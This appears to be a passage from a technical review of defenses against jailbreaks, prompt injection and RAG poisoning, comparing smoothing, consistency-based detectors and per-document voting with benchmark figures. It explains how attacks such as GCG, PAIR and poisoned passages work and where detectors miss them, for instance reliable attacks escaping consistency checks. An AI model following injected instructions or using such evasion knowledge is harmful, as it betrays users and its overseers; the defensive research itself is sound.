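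Ji and colleagues tested 50 harmful requests with GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN, which refines handwritten jailbreaks by a process modeled on evolution. They measured helpfulness by the share of prompts for which the model followed checkable instructions, such as writing only in lower case. They also used AlpacaEval, which here measures how often GPT-4 prefers the model's answer to one from an older OpenAI model. The table gives some of the results for Vicuna 13B.

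| Defense | GCG ASR | PAIR ASR | AutoDAN ASR | Instructions followed | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 46.8% | 86.9% |
| SmoothLLM, swap | 0% | 46% | 56% | 18.7% | 58.7% |
| Spelling correction | 14% | 52% | 50% | 42.9% | 81.9% |
| Paraphrase | 12% | 40% | 52% | 40.7% | 76.0% |
| Summary | 4% | 28% | 28% | 29.1% | 63.1% |
| Learned choice of rewrite | 2% | 20% | 26% | 44.2% | 84.4% |

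Correcting the spelling is the mildest of the single rewrites in the table and protects least. It barely changes a fluent prompt, so about half of the PAIR and AutoDAN attacks still work. Summarizing, the most drastic rewrite, stops more of them but does the most harm to ordinary requests because it drops details that users care about.

The method in the last row appears to avoid this trade-off. It uses a small neural network to set the odds of each rewrite based on the prompt. The network more often chose summaries and reformatting for attacks, and spelling and tense changes for ordinary requests. In effect, it learned to recognize likely attacks and alter them more heavily, so part of the improvement comes from detection rather than averaging.

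The learned version was trained on GCG and PAIR attacks and on prompts from the same instruction-following benchmark used in the test, though not the same examples. It was not trained on AutoDAN attacks but still did well against them. On GPT-3.5, it cut PAIR's ASR from 92% to 28%, while the share of instructions followed fell only from 60.8% to 58.7%. On Llama 2 7B, it cut PAIR's ASR from 86% to 24% and stopped every AutoDAN attack, but the share of instructions followed fell from 44.7% to 31.1%.

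### Adding noise inside the model

A language model converts each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers, before processing it. These numbers can be changed slightly, so a defense can work in a way closer to the original image method. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (Hase, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) describes RESTA, which adds random noise to the embeddings of the user's text but not to those of the developer's instructions.

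RESTA also votes earlier. It makes ten noisy copies of the prompt, and the model predicts the next token of the response for each copy. The system adds the most common prediction to all ten copies and repeats the process. After 20 tokens the voting stops, and the model finishes the response from the original prompt. Hase and colleagues chose this design because a response that opens with refusal or agreement usually continues that way. The defense needs no judge, and the extra computation ends after those 20 tokens, but only someone with access to the model's internals can use it.

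They tested the method on published attack prompts from JailbreakBench. On Vicuna 13B, GCG's ASR was 94% without a defense, 7% with SmoothLLM and 2% with RESTA at its stronger reported noise level. For PAIR, the corresponding figures were 84.1%, 65.8% and 30.4%. At that noise level, Vicuna's AlpacaEval score fell from 61.5% to 50.3%, and the share of prompts for which it followed instructions fell from 47% to 27.5%. SmoothLLM did more damage, with scores of 27.8% and 24%. (These AlpacaEval scores use a different reference model from the one in Ji and colleagues' tests, so the two sets aren't comparable.)

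Less noise preserves more helpfulness but lets more attacks through. At a lower noise setting, Vicuna kept an AlpacaEval score of 60.5% and followed instructions 44.4% of the time, but half of the PAIR attacks succeeded. The success rate of a third attack, which improves its suffix through random changes, fell from 96% to 44% on Vicuna and from 69% to zero on Llama 2 7B. Those two results used different types and amounts of noise. A defender must choose one setting before knowing which attack will come, so the best figure for each attack overstates what a single system would achieve.

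Hase and colleagues also ran the token vote with altered characters instead of noisy embeddings. The attack success rate was then 44% for GCG and 63.4% for PAIR, so most of RESTA's advantage seems to come from the embedding noise rather than from voting on tokens.

### Disrupting and then repairing

The newest of these systems combines typos with rewriting. In *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue that models behave unpredictably on garbled text because they saw little of it in training. Their system, DR-Smoothing, first damages each copy by changing random characters or words, then repairs it with one of SemanticSmooth's seven rewrites. The damage is meant to break the attack, and the repair to give the model a readable prompt. The judge then decides whether each response is an answer or a refusal. If answers win the vote,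 the system responds to the original prompt, and otherwise it returns one of the refusals. (The "guarantee" in the title assumes that a single altered copy already draws a refusal well over half the time.)

The same test included the earlier defenses. The attacks included PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo, a newer method that combines jailbreak strategies. Each cell in the table gives the ASR for PAIR, the ASR for AutoDAN-Turbo and the share of instructions followed, all in percent. In both SemanticSmooth and DR-Smoothing, the choice of rewrite is learned.

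| Defense | Vicuna 7B | Llama 2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98, 80, 38.1 | 12, 31, 36.6 | 32, 60, 61.6 | 56, 64, 63.2 |
| Erase-and-check | 6, 37, 19.3 | 2, 14, 17.2 | 6, 34, 34.4 | 8, 40, 47.2 |
| SmoothLLM | 52, 52, 19.8 | 6, 24, 17.0 | 24, 53, 31.3 | 34, 56, 44.0 |
| SemanticSmooth | 22, 44, 35.4 | 4, 6, 30.9 | 14, 46, 56.2 | 24, 38, 58.7 |
| DR-Smoothing | 20, 38, 36.7 | 2, 1, 33.6 | 10, 38, 58.0 | 12, 31, 61.2 |

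DR-Smoothing also cut GCG's ASR to 1% or less on the three open models. It had lower ASRs than SemanticSmooth throughout and followed more instructions, although the differences were often small. Erase-and-check stopped more PAIR attacks on three of the four models, but it interfered far more with ordinary requests. AutoDAN-Turbo still succeeded on more than 30% of requests on every model except Llama 2.

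It's hard to tell how much of the gain in helpfulness comes from the repair step. DR-Smoothing answers the original prompt when a request passes the vote, whereas SmoothLLM and SemanticSmooth return an answer to an altered copy. That difference alone would improve the scores on harmless requests. When Lin, Niu and colleagues removed the repair step, GCG's ASR rose from 0% to 7.2% on Vicuna and from 1% to 10.3% on Qwen2.5, but they didn't report the effect on helpfulness.

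The extra steps also take time. A response took 0.7 seconds without the defense, 1.6 seconds with two copies and 7.7 seconds with ten.

### Why attacks in ordinary language are harder to stop

In all these tests, GCG almost stops working, while attacks in ordinary language often keep a substantial share of their success. A nonsense suffix depends on its exact characters, but a jailbreak such as a role-play scenario works through its meaning, as an innocent request does, so an alteration small enough to preserve the request will tend to preserve the jailbreak too. The ASRs above are for attacks built against undefended models, which is the easier case for a defender.

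Lin, Niu and colleagues measured this difference using ten copies of each prompt, with 10% of each copy altered. Changing characters cut GCG's ASR from 95% to between 3% and 10%, but PAIR's only from 98% to between 72% and 78%. Changing whole words, which damages the meaning more, worked better against PAIR, cutting its ASR to between 50% and 60%, but worse against GCG, whose ASR was between 17% and 26%.

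Rewriting a prompt can still help if it removes the story that led the model to comply and leaves the harmful request exposed. But a faithful rewrite may keep both the story and the request. In one of Ji and colleagues' examples, the summary of a role-play jailbreak preserved the fictional setting, the harmful request and the opening words the model was told to use.

Paraphrasing a harmful request can make a model more likely to accept it. Zhang and colleagues tested a defense that paraphrases each prompt once, with no vote, on plainly harmful requests without a jailbreak. Five of the six models accepted more of these requests with the defense than without it, and the acceptance rate of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 7.5% to 31.5%. SmoothLLM lowered the rate on all six models, by at most four percentage points.

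*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) is the best recent test on newer models. It tried 100 ordinary-language jailbreaks, mostly collected from public sources such as Reddit and GitHub, on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Without a defense, Gemma 4, DeepSeek-R1, OLMo 3.1 and Qwen 3.6 refused all 100, while Microsoft's Phi-4 complied with 24 and IBM's Granite 4.1 with 56. The average ASR across the six models was 13.3%.

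Neither kind of smoothing reduced that average. It was 15.2% with SmoothLLM, which used ten copies with 10% of characters swapped, and 16.0% with seven meaning-preserving rewrites. SmoothLLM reduced Granite's ASR from 56% to 49%, a difference that could be chance, but raised Phi-4's from 24% to 38%. Rewriting raised the ASR of both models, to 62.5% for Granite and 32% for Phi-4.

Pratap and colleagues suspect that typos leave a jailbreak's meaning intact but disturb the surface features that trigger Phi-4's refusals. Voting may also contribute by making jailbreaks succeed more reliably if they already work on most single attempts. The increase for Phi-4 would be statistically significant on its own ($p \approx 0.03$), but it was the largest of 30 comparisons between a model and a defense, so it may partly be due to chance. The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of defense.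 For the four models that refused everything without a defense, the jailbreak success rate never exceeded 4% with either kind of smoothing.

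## The case for detection: inconsistent responses as a sign of manipulation

If a jailbreak works on seven out of ten altered copies of a prompt, a majority vote lets the attack through and discards the three refusals. A defender can instead treat such a split as a sign of manipulation, because a model rarely refuses three times out of ten when someone makes a harmless request, such as asking for a bread recipe.

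The argument assumes that attacks end up close to the boundary between refusal and compliance. An automated attack keeps changing a prompt until the model complies and then stops, so the finished prompt may have only just crossed that boundary. If copies of the prompt are changed slightly, the model will refuse some of them. An ordinary request is far from the boundary, so the model's answers should stay much the same after similar changes.

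If that is right, the defender doesn't need to know the correct answer, recognize the attack or know what the attacker wants. This is especially useful against prompt injection, where a successful attack may contain nothing that looks harmful. For example, if hidden instructions cause a spam filter to label a scam "not spam", a judge that checks for refusals or dangerous content would find neither.

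The idea comes from work on image classifiers. Feature squeezing, a method from 2017, simplifies an image by reducing its color depth or smoothing it slightly, then compares the classifier's outputs for the two versions. An ordinary photograph gets nearly the same output both times. A large difference suggests that the original contained a finely tuned pattern that the simplification destroyed.

### JailGuard

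*JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applied the same principle to language models. The detector makes eight altered copies of each text prompt. For each copy, it randomly chooses to add punctuation, translate the prompt into another language and back, or insert a mask symbol in random places. It inserts more symbols into sentences whose words recur often in the prompt, because role-play jailbreaks tend to repeat a character's name and rules.

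The model answers all eight copies, and the detector converts each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning. Let $S_{ij}$ be the similarity between answers $i$ and $j$, which is 1 when their vectors point in the same direction. JailGuard rescales each answer's similarities so that they add up to 1:

$$Q_i(k) = \frac{S_{ik}}{\sum_{m} S_{im}}$$

It then compares every pair of answers using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions:

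$$D_{ij} = \sum_k Q_i(k) \log \frac{Q_i(k)}{Q_j(k)}$$

If any $D_{ij}$ reaches 0.02, JailGuard flags the prompt.

A single unusual answer can trigger JailGuard's alarm. If seven answers are identical and the eighth has a similarity of 0.8 to each of them, the largest divergence is about 0.012, which is too low to raise an alarm, but a similarity of 0.7 increases it to about 0.030, which is enough. JailGuard also flags any prompt for which all eight answers contain refusal phrases, because an attack that fails on every copy would otherwise look consistent.

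The text dataset had 6,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 attacks, half of them jailbreaks and half prompt injections. All the attacks had worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model JailGuard was protecting. The table shows how often each method caught an attack and how often it flagged a harmless prompt. Some of the false-alarm rates are calculated from the reported precision.

| Method | Attacks detected | False alarms |
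|---|---|---|
| JailGuard | 86.1% | 13.8% |
| JailGuard's copies, with a vote on refusals | 41.8% | 4.8% |
| SmoothLLM, swap | 45.0% | 6.1% |
| Asking a model whether the prompt is an attack | 87.8% | 37.6% |

The first two rows use the same altered copies, so the difference comes from how the detector uses the answers. Flagging any disagreement among the answers caught twice as many attacks as voting did, but it raised almost three times as many false alarms. Much of the gain came from catching prompt injections, which a vote on refusals tends to miss because a model that follows injected instructions doesn't refuse.

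These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because Zhang, Zhang and colleagues reported results for the whole dataset, including the 70% they had used to choose the threshold and the mix of alterations.

With the eight copies run in parallel, a check takes one to two seconds and uses 3,600 to 4,000 tokens, which cost about one cent at GPT-3.5's prices. In a smaller test, detection rose from 66% with two copies to 100% with 32, but overall accuracy peaked between six and 14 copies and then fell. A single pair of answers can trigger the alarm, so each extra copy adds another chance that a harmless prompt will produce an odd answer and set it off. One false alarm came from a question about whether Antarctica is at the North or South Pole. The answers agreed on the facts, but a few used very different wording.

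### Measuring how sharply refusals change

*Gradient Cuff* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2024) tries to measure closeness to the boundary more directly. In the first of its two steps, the model answers the prompt $N$ times, and the system rejects the prompt if more than half of the answers are refusals. Let $f(x)$ be the share of answers to prompt $x$ that are not refusals.

If the prompt passes, the system adds a small random shift $\mu u_i$ to the embeddings of all its tokens and measures the share again. It does this for $P$ random directions and combines the results into an estimate of the slope:

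$$g(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{P} \frac{f(x + \mu u_i) - f(x)}{\mu}\, u_i$$

When the vector $g(x)$ is long, small shifts change the refusal rate greatly. The system rejects the prompt if the vector's length exceeds a threshold. The defender sets this threshold by testing harmless prompts and accepting some rate of wrongful rejection, such as 5%.

The tests applied six jailbreak methods to 100 harmful requests. On Llama 2 7B, the first step alone caught 69.8% of attacks, and both steps together caught 88.3%. On Vicuna 7B, which refuses less readily, the second step raised detection more, from 29.6% to 74.3%. The system wrongly rejected 2.2% of harmless prompts on Llama 2 and 3.4% on Vicuna.

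The second step may partly measure sampling noise rather than slope. If the model refuses a jailbreak 30% of the time no matter how the embeddings shift, the true slope is zero. But with only ten answers per measurement, the observed refusal rate could easily range from 10% to 50%, and the formula would give a nonzero slope. A harmless question that the model never refuses gives a slope of zero every time. The method may therefore detect prompts that the model refuses only some of the time, as well as prompts whose refusal rate changes steeply, which is still useful to the defender.

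With the settings Hu and colleagues used, ten answers and ten directions, checking a prompt can take $N(P+1) = 110$ model calls. The defender also needs access to the model's embeddings. Because the method measures only refusals, it does little against prompt injections that ask for something the model would not refuse.

### Changing the task instead of the wording

To detect prompt injection, a defense can instead compare an AI agent's actions with and without the user's request. An agent is a model that acts by calling tools, such as email or a payment service, and it should choose its actions based on what the user asked for. If it takes the same action without the request, the instruction probably came from somewhere else.

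*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) builds a detector on this idea by running the agent twice at each step. The original run has the user's task and everything the agent has retrieved so far. The masked run replaces the user's task with a neutral instruction to summarize the retrieved material and carry out any instructions in it. If the material contains no instructions, the masked run should produce a summary and no tool calls. If both runs make similar tool calls, MELON stops the agent before it acts.

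MELON keeps a list of all the tool calls from masked runs because the two runs can reach the injected task at different times. The original run may finish part of the user's task first, while the masked run, which has no user task, starts on the injected one immediately. A simpler detector that raised an alarm whenever the masked run called a tool would interrupt users unnecessarily, because many injections fail to divert the original run.

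JailGuard flags an input when its runs disagree, whereas MELON flags one when its runs agree. Zhu and colleagues also set MELON's temperature to zero, so it doesn't rely on random sampling. Both detectors change the input in a way that should affect honest and manipulated behavior differently. A jailbreak may depend on its wording, while an injected command still takes effect when the user's task is removed.

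The team tested MELON on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates agents for banking, travel, Slack and office work, using 629 attack cases with four styles of injection each. With GPT-4o as the agent, MELON cut the average attack success rate from 16.1% to 0.24%, and the rate for the strongest style from 51.0% to 0.95%. It also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed with no attack present from 80.4% to 68.0%. Adding a repeat of the user's request to the prompt raised that share to 76.3%, with an average attack success rate of 0.32%. MELON's masked runs roughly double the number of model calls.

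MELON raised false alarms on nine of the 97 ordinary tasks, or 9.3%. In all nine, the user had told the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues argue that these requests are real security risks because nobody has checked the instructions. But users often want an agent to work this way. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) give the example of an agent that is asked to summarize a software issue, finds that the issue depends on another, and decides to summarize both. They point out that agents also have to follow outside instructions in tool documentation.

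MELON also compares only tool calls, so it misses attacks that work through the agent's written reply, for instance by persuading the user to make an expensive purchase. Such attacks made up 48 of the 66 that got past it on three models.

### Planting a known answer

Known-answer detection makes the comparison even simpler by giving the model a task with only one correct answer. Before an application uses a piece of retrieved text, it sends the text to a separate detection model, with an instruction to repeat a secret string and ignore everything that follows. *DataSentinel* (2025) uses seven random characters as the secret and gives the rule as

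$$\text{contaminated if } k \notin g(s_d \,\|\, x), \text{ otherwise clean}$$

where $k$ is the secret, $s_d$ the instruction, $x$ the retrieved text and $g$ the detection model. The vertical bars mean that the instruction and the text are joined into one prompt. If the secret is missing from the output, something in the text has presumably distracted the model.

*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) reported mixed results from an early test with GPT-4. The method's false alarm rate was zero on six of seven kinds of task and 7% on the seventh, detecting hate speech. It missed between 0% and 12% of injections that combined several tricks. When the application's job was correcting grammar, however, it missed far more of some simpler attacks, including 86% of those that pretended the original task was already complete. An injection can apparently divert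 the model from the application's task without diverting it from the detector's.

*DataSentinel* tries to close this gap by training the detection model to be more susceptible to injected instructions than an ordinary one. But later attacks exploited a structural weakness in the design. Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025) explain in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* that the secret is in the same prompt as the untrusted text, and the test works only if the model follows the instructions in that text, so the attacker has some control over the result.

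### Uncertainty about facts

Manipulation may also leave traces within a single response, if it makes the model less certain about its output. Fastowski, Prenkaj and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Falsehoods*, studied attackers who can alter a user's prompt before it reaches the model, for example by controlling a browser extension. To make the model answer a factual question wrongly, the attacker secretly adds an instruction to give a wrong answer, a false statement about the subject, or an unrelated fact.

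The instruction succeeded most often, up to about 85% of the time, but the wrong answers it produced also showed high uncertainty. The team trained classifiers to use the uncertainty of the responses to distinguish attacked questions from untouched ones. For a specific attack, the average area under the curve (AUC) reached about 95%. The AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen attacked question a higher score than a randomly chosen untouched one, so guessing would give 50%.

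That result depends on knowing which attack to expect. Fastowski and colleagues report that detecting attacks in general "remains challenging". This may be because the attacks mislead the model in different ways. A model told to answer wrongly has many wrong answers to choose from, while a model given one false statement may repeat it with confidence.

### Honest inputs that scatter

All of these detectors infer manipulation from a pattern in the responses, but the same pattern can occur without manipulation. JailGuard raised false alarms on open-ended requests, such as one for "names for a friendly group in telegram". Many answers to that request are equally correct, so a model can answer it differently every time.

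Ambiguous questions can also produce inconsistent answers. Someone who repeatedly asks "When did the team win the championship?" without naming the team may get several different years. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Disambiguate*, find such questions using almost the same procedure as JailGuard. They make small changes to a question, such as swapping in a synonym or expanding a contraction, collect answers to all the versions and measure how much they disagree. Their system reports high disagreement as ambiguity, whereas JailGuard would report it as an attack.

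Disagreement was only a modest guide to ambiguity. The rule-based version of their detector had an average AUC between 0.62 and 0.64 across four sets of text and image questions, depending on the models. The best result was 0.79, on questions about images, and the worst was 0.50, the same as guessing. Chen and colleagues note that varied answers to a fixed question may come from an unreliable model or from a question with several valid readings, and that it's impossible to tell which from the answers alone. A deliberate attack could also cause varied answers.

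Using several different models doesn't remove the problem. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 language models and three doctoral students classify 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. The models disagreed with one another most on the texts that also divided the students. When the team clarified a vague set of coding rules, agreement rose both among the humans and between humans and models. Disagreement between models may therefore come from an unclear text or instruction, even when nobody has tampered with either.

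Refusals can also be mixed without any jailbreak, as with the copyright requests in Larsen's data. A detector that looks for mixed refusals will tend to flag people who ask about such borderline subjects, whatever their intentions.

### Manipulation that stays consistent

Consistent answers don't reliably indicate safety either. Some of the attacks that JailGuard missed were requests for mildly harmful help in the form of a story. The model handled these like ordinary requests, giving much the same answer to every copy of a given prompt.

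An attack's chance of escaping detection rises steeply with its reliability. Suppose an attack works on each altered copy with probability $s$, independently of the others, and the detector flags even one refusal among eight answers. The attack escapes only if it works on all eight copies, which happens with probability $s^8$.

| Share of copies on which the attack works | Chance that the detector misses it |
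|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 95% | 66% |
| 99% | 92% |

The detector is best at catching attacks that often fail anyway. An attacker with several working prompts has good reason to keep the most reliable one, even without knowing that a detector exists. A test set with many unreliable attacks will therefore make the detector look more effective than it is against the attacks people prefer to use.

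False information in a source can be just as stable. If every run includes the same poisoned web page, the model may repeat the page's claim every time, and rewording the question won't help. The page's influence becomes visible only if some runs leave it out. Systems that give separate documents to separate runs allow that comparison, and some withhold the answer when the runs disagree.

### When attacks are rare

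Even a detector with good test results can produce mostly false alarms in practice if attacks are rare. About 81% of the text prompts JailGuard flagged in its dataset were attacks, but attacks made up 40% of all the text prompts there, a higher share than almost any service would see.

In an invented example, a service receives one million requests a day, of which 1,000 are attacks. Its detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 10% of harmless requests. Each day it flags 900 attacks and 99,900 of the 999,000 harmless requests, so fewer than one in 100 flagged requests is an attack.

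The next table, also based on invented numbers, shows the share of alarms that are real for a detector that catches 90% of attacks.

| Attacks as a share of all requests | 10% false alarms | 1% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 86% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 8% | 48% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 8% | 47% |

Improving the detection rate barely helps. Even if the detector in the example caught every attack, only about 1% of its alarms would be real. The false-alarm rate matters most, and JailGuard's 13.8% and MELON's 9.3% are far too high for a service that blocks every flagged request from the general public. MELON's rate may matter less in practice if few users ask agents to follow instructions from outside sources.

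Azov, Rivlin and Shtar designed a newer detector, *SALLIE* (2026), with this problem in mind. It examines a model's internal activity as the model reads a prompt once, which avoids the repeated calls that comparison methods need. The team set its thresholds to keep the false-alarm rate below 0.1% on harmless prompts in the validation data, but one version had a rate of 0.5% on new text prompts. A threshold that works on one set of harmless prompts may not work on another.

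A high false-alarm rate is easier to accept if an alarm leads only to a closer check. A defender could also reverse the order, running a filter that takes little compute on every request and comparing multiple responses only for the requests it flags. If 10% of the flagged requests were attacks, half of the alarms from the detector in the invented example would be real, compared with fewer than 1% before. This assumes that the detector's error rates are no higher on flagged requests than on ordinary traffic. They might well be higher, because the harmless requests that a filter flags are often borderline ones that a model answers inconsistently.

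## The case for voting across separate documents and separate models

A vote among repeated runs can't correct a flaw that all the runs share, such as a poisoned web page in the prompt or a weakness in the model. Some defenders therefore run the model separately on each of ten web pages, or run models built by different developers, and take a vote among the answers. They assume the attacker can't compromise most of the pages or models.

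### One vote per document

Many systems answer a question by first searching for relevant text, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The search returns perhaps ten passages, and the model reads them all with the question, so a single bad passage can determine the answer. Google's AI Overview once suggested putting glue on pizza because of unreliable content on a web page. An attacker can cause such errors deliberately by publishing a page that lists Mount Fuji as the world's highest mountain or one that contains hidden instructions.

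*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposed RobustRAG, a system that asks the model the same question once for each passage, showing it only that passage, and then combines the answers. The runs use greedy decoding, so they differ only in the passage provided. The paper assumes a strong attacker, who may know everything about the defense, write anything in a limited number of passages and place them anywhere in the search results.

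Multiple-choice questions are the simplest case because the system only has to count votes. If an attacker gets two poisoned passages into the top ten, these replace the two lowest-ranked clean passages, which leaves eight clean votes. Each passage reaches only one run, so the attacker controls at most two votes, whatever the poisoned passages contain. The attacker does the most damage by giving both votes to the runner-up.

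| Eight honest votes | Result after two poisoned votes | Certificate? |
|---|---|---|
| 7 for Everest, 1 for K2 | 7 to 3 | Yes |
| 5 for Everest, 2 for K2, 1 for Makalu | 5 to 4 | Yes |
| 5 for Everest, 3 for K2 | 5 to 5 | No |
| 4 for Everest, 3 for K2, 1 for Makalu | 4 to 5 | No |

The system can certify the answer when its lead among the honest votes is larger than the number of poisoned passages. Unlike certificates for randomized smoothing, this one doesn't rely on an estimate from a sample, because the system counts every vote.

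Xiang and colleagues compute certificates on test questions, where they know which passages are unpoisoned and what the right answer is. The resulting certified accuracy measures performance on a benchmark, not whether a particular answer is safe for a user to trust. A live system has only the ten votes. But if no more than two passages are poisoned, a lead of three or more votes means that the winner also leads among the unpoisoned passages.

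### Combining answers in free text

Most questions have no fixed list of answers. "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer, but a program that compares strings would count them as different. RobustRAG handles this in two ways.

One method is to vote on keywords. The system extracts the informative words and phrases from each answer, counts each once per answer, and discards those that appear in too few answers. It then asks the model to answer the question from the remaining keywords, without any passages.

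With ten passages and the default settings, the defense keeps a keyword if it appears in at least 20% of the answers, excluding "I don't know" responses. When all ten passages produce an answer, a keyword needs two mentions, so one poisoned passage can't get "Fuji" accepted, but two can. When only five passages produce an answer, a single mention is enough. Raising the threshold removes more malicious keywords but also more legitimate ones.

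To certify an answer, Xiang and colleagues sort the honest keywords into those that will survive whatever the attacker does, those that never will, and those close enough to the threshold that the attacker can determine whether they survive. They then try every combination of the keywords in the third group and record the worst final answer. If that group has more than about 15 keywords, there are too many combinations to try and the question gets no certificate.

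The other method votes on tokens, much as RESTA does, but each copy contains a different passage instead of added noise. The model computes next-token probabilities for each passage, and the system adds them up and picks the token with the highest total. Since a probability can't exceed 1, one poisoned passage can add at most 1 to any token's total. If the leading token is ahead by more than 1 among the clean passages, one poisoned passage can't change which token is picked.

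For long answers, the system also requires the top token to lead by a minimum margin. If no token does, the system uses the token the model would have chosen without any passages, which the attacker can't influence. This reduces quality less than one might expect, because many words in a paragraph follow from the words before them.

The next table gives results for Llama 2 7B with ten passages from Google Search, one of them poisoned. RealtimeQA contains questions about recent news, and Natural Questions contains questions that people typed into Google. Each row is based on 100 questions.

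| Task and method | Accuracy with no defense or attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 79% | 78% | 69% |
| RealtimeQA, keywords | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| RealtimeQA, tokens | 61% | 61% | 31% |
| Natural Questions, keywords | 57% | 56% | 31% |
| Natural Questions, tokens | 57% | 53% | 36% |

The defense reduces accuracy only slightly on these questions. The certificate covers nearly nine in ten of the correct answers on multiple choice, but only between half and two-thirds on free text. Results for Mistral 7B were similar, with certified accuracy of 71% on multiple choice and 26% to 38% on short answers.

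An answer can withstand an attack even if it has no certificate. When Xiang and colleagues ran real attacks on Llama 2 with RealtimeQA questions, prompt injection succeeded 97% of the time against the undefended system, 12% against keyword voting and 5% against token voting. For PoisonedRAG, an attack that plants false facts, the rates were 76%, 11% and 3%. Keyword voting's accuracy stayed at 64% under both attacks.

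The certified figures fall as the attacker controls more passages, and reach zero when five of the ten are poisoned. No method of counting could avoid that, because even a person with no other knowledge couldn't find the right answer if the attacker supplied half the evidence.

Ten separate runs take less than ten times as long as a single run over all the passages, because each reads only one passage. On one graphics processor, RobustRAG took between 1.2 and 3.7 times as long as the undefended system. Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, measured a larger gap, with about 3.2 seconds per question for the defended system and 0.5 for the undefended one.

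### When the answer is spread over several documents

Reading passages separately works badly when no single passage contains the answer. RobustRAG can put several passages in each group so the model can combine them, but this leaves fewer votes. Token voting had lowered Mistral's accuracy by seven points, and using groups of three removed that loss. But ten passages then form only four groups, so two poisoned passages in different groups would control half the votes.

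*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) criticizes RobustRAG for losing accuracy when there is no attack and for performing poorly on longer answers. *ReliabilityRAG* instead looks for a majority of documents that are consistent with one another. The paper also notes that documents lower in the search results tend to be noisier and easier for an attacker to corrupt, which is a reason not to give all ten an equal vote.

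Two defenses from 2026 also rely on a majority, but they look for it among the documents before the model answers. Both convert text into vectors and look for the region where most of the vectors lie.

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) retrieves eight texts and forms all 56 possible sets of three. It turns each set into a vector and picks the set whose vector has the smallest ball around it that contains more than half of all the vectors. It then averages the vectors of the three texts in that set, giving more weight to those closest to the question, and passes the average to the model. The number of sets grows quickly with more texts, so when there are more than 200 sets, the system checks a random sample of 200. With 16 texts, sampling cut the time per question from 68 seconds to 11.

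The method needs most of the sets to be free of poison. With one poisoned document among eight, 35 of the 56 sets are clean, but with two, only 20 are. A plain vote among eight documents could survive two poisoned ones if the other six agreed, so combining documents into sets makes the defense less tolerant of poisoning. Tan and colleagues describe their main tests as having 20% of the documents poisoned, which rounds down to one in eight.

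PRA-RAG's certificate also guarantees something different. It bounds the angle by which an attacker can shift the selected vector, but doesn't establish that the answer stays correct. The bounds are loose, averaging between 1.2 and 1.6 radians under attack for Mistral 7B and between 1.7 and 2.3 for Vicuna 7B. Two vectors at right angles, which have nothing in common by this measure, are 1.57 radians apart. Concluding that the selected set is clean also requires assuming that sets with a poisoned text lie at some distance from the clean ones.

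In practice PRA-RAG blocked attacks well. On Natural Questions with Mistral, PoisonedRAG succeeded 46% of the time with no defense, 9% with RobustRAG's keyword voting and 1% with PRA-RAG. But on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one article, PRA-RAG blocked more attacks than RobustRAG and still gave fewer correct answers. Attacks succeeded 3% of the time against PRA-RAG and 24% against RobustRAG, while accuracy under attack was 37% for PRA-RAG and 56% for RobustRAG.

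RAGSentinel, the system that Quan and colleagues built, removes suspicious documents and lets the model read the rest together. A separate, smaller model called an encoder reads the question alone and then the question with each document. The change in the encoder's internal state gives one vector per document. The system subtracts the average of these vectors, which mostly reflects the shared topic, and finds the geometric median of the remainders $z_1, \dots, z_k$:

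$$c = \arg\min_x \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lVert x - z_i \rVert$$

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the documents. One extreme document can shift an average by any amount, but it has only a limited effect on the median as long as most documents are benign. The system scores each document by how far its direction differs from the median's and from those of its nearest neighbors. It then drops the outliers and keeps at most half of the documents, rounded up.

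Quan and colleagues compared it with RobustRAG on Mistral 7B, with one poisoned document among ten. Each cell in the table gives accuracy with no attack, then accuracy and ASR under PoisonedRAG. MS MARCO is a set of questions from users of Microsoft's search engine.

| Dataset | No defense | RobustRAG | RAGSentinel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 71%, 53%, 40% | 64%, 69%, 11% | 69%, 63%, 4% |
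| HotpotQA | 73%, 38%, 60% | 57%, 57%, 30% | 68%, 63%, 9% |
| MS MARCO | 82%, 59%, 34% | 87%, 87%, 3% | 82%, 77%, 5% |

The largest difference is on HotpotQA, where separate reading lowers RobustRAG's accuracy by 16 points and still lets 30% of attacks through. Few single passages fully answer a HotpotQA question, so there are probably few votes from clean passages, and the poisoned one counts for more. RAGSentinel puts the documents that pass its filter into one context, so the model can combine their facts. But a poisoned document that passes the filter also enters that context and can sway the whole answer. RobustRAG did better on MS MARCO, where one passage is usually enough.

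Quan and colleagues prove that the filter removes every poisoned document if fewer than half the documents are poisoned, the honest ones lie close together in the encoder's space, and every poisoned one lies far enough from every honest one. A defender can't check the last two conditions without already knowing which documents are poisoned. RobustRAG's certificate assumes nothing about the poisoned passages except how many there are.

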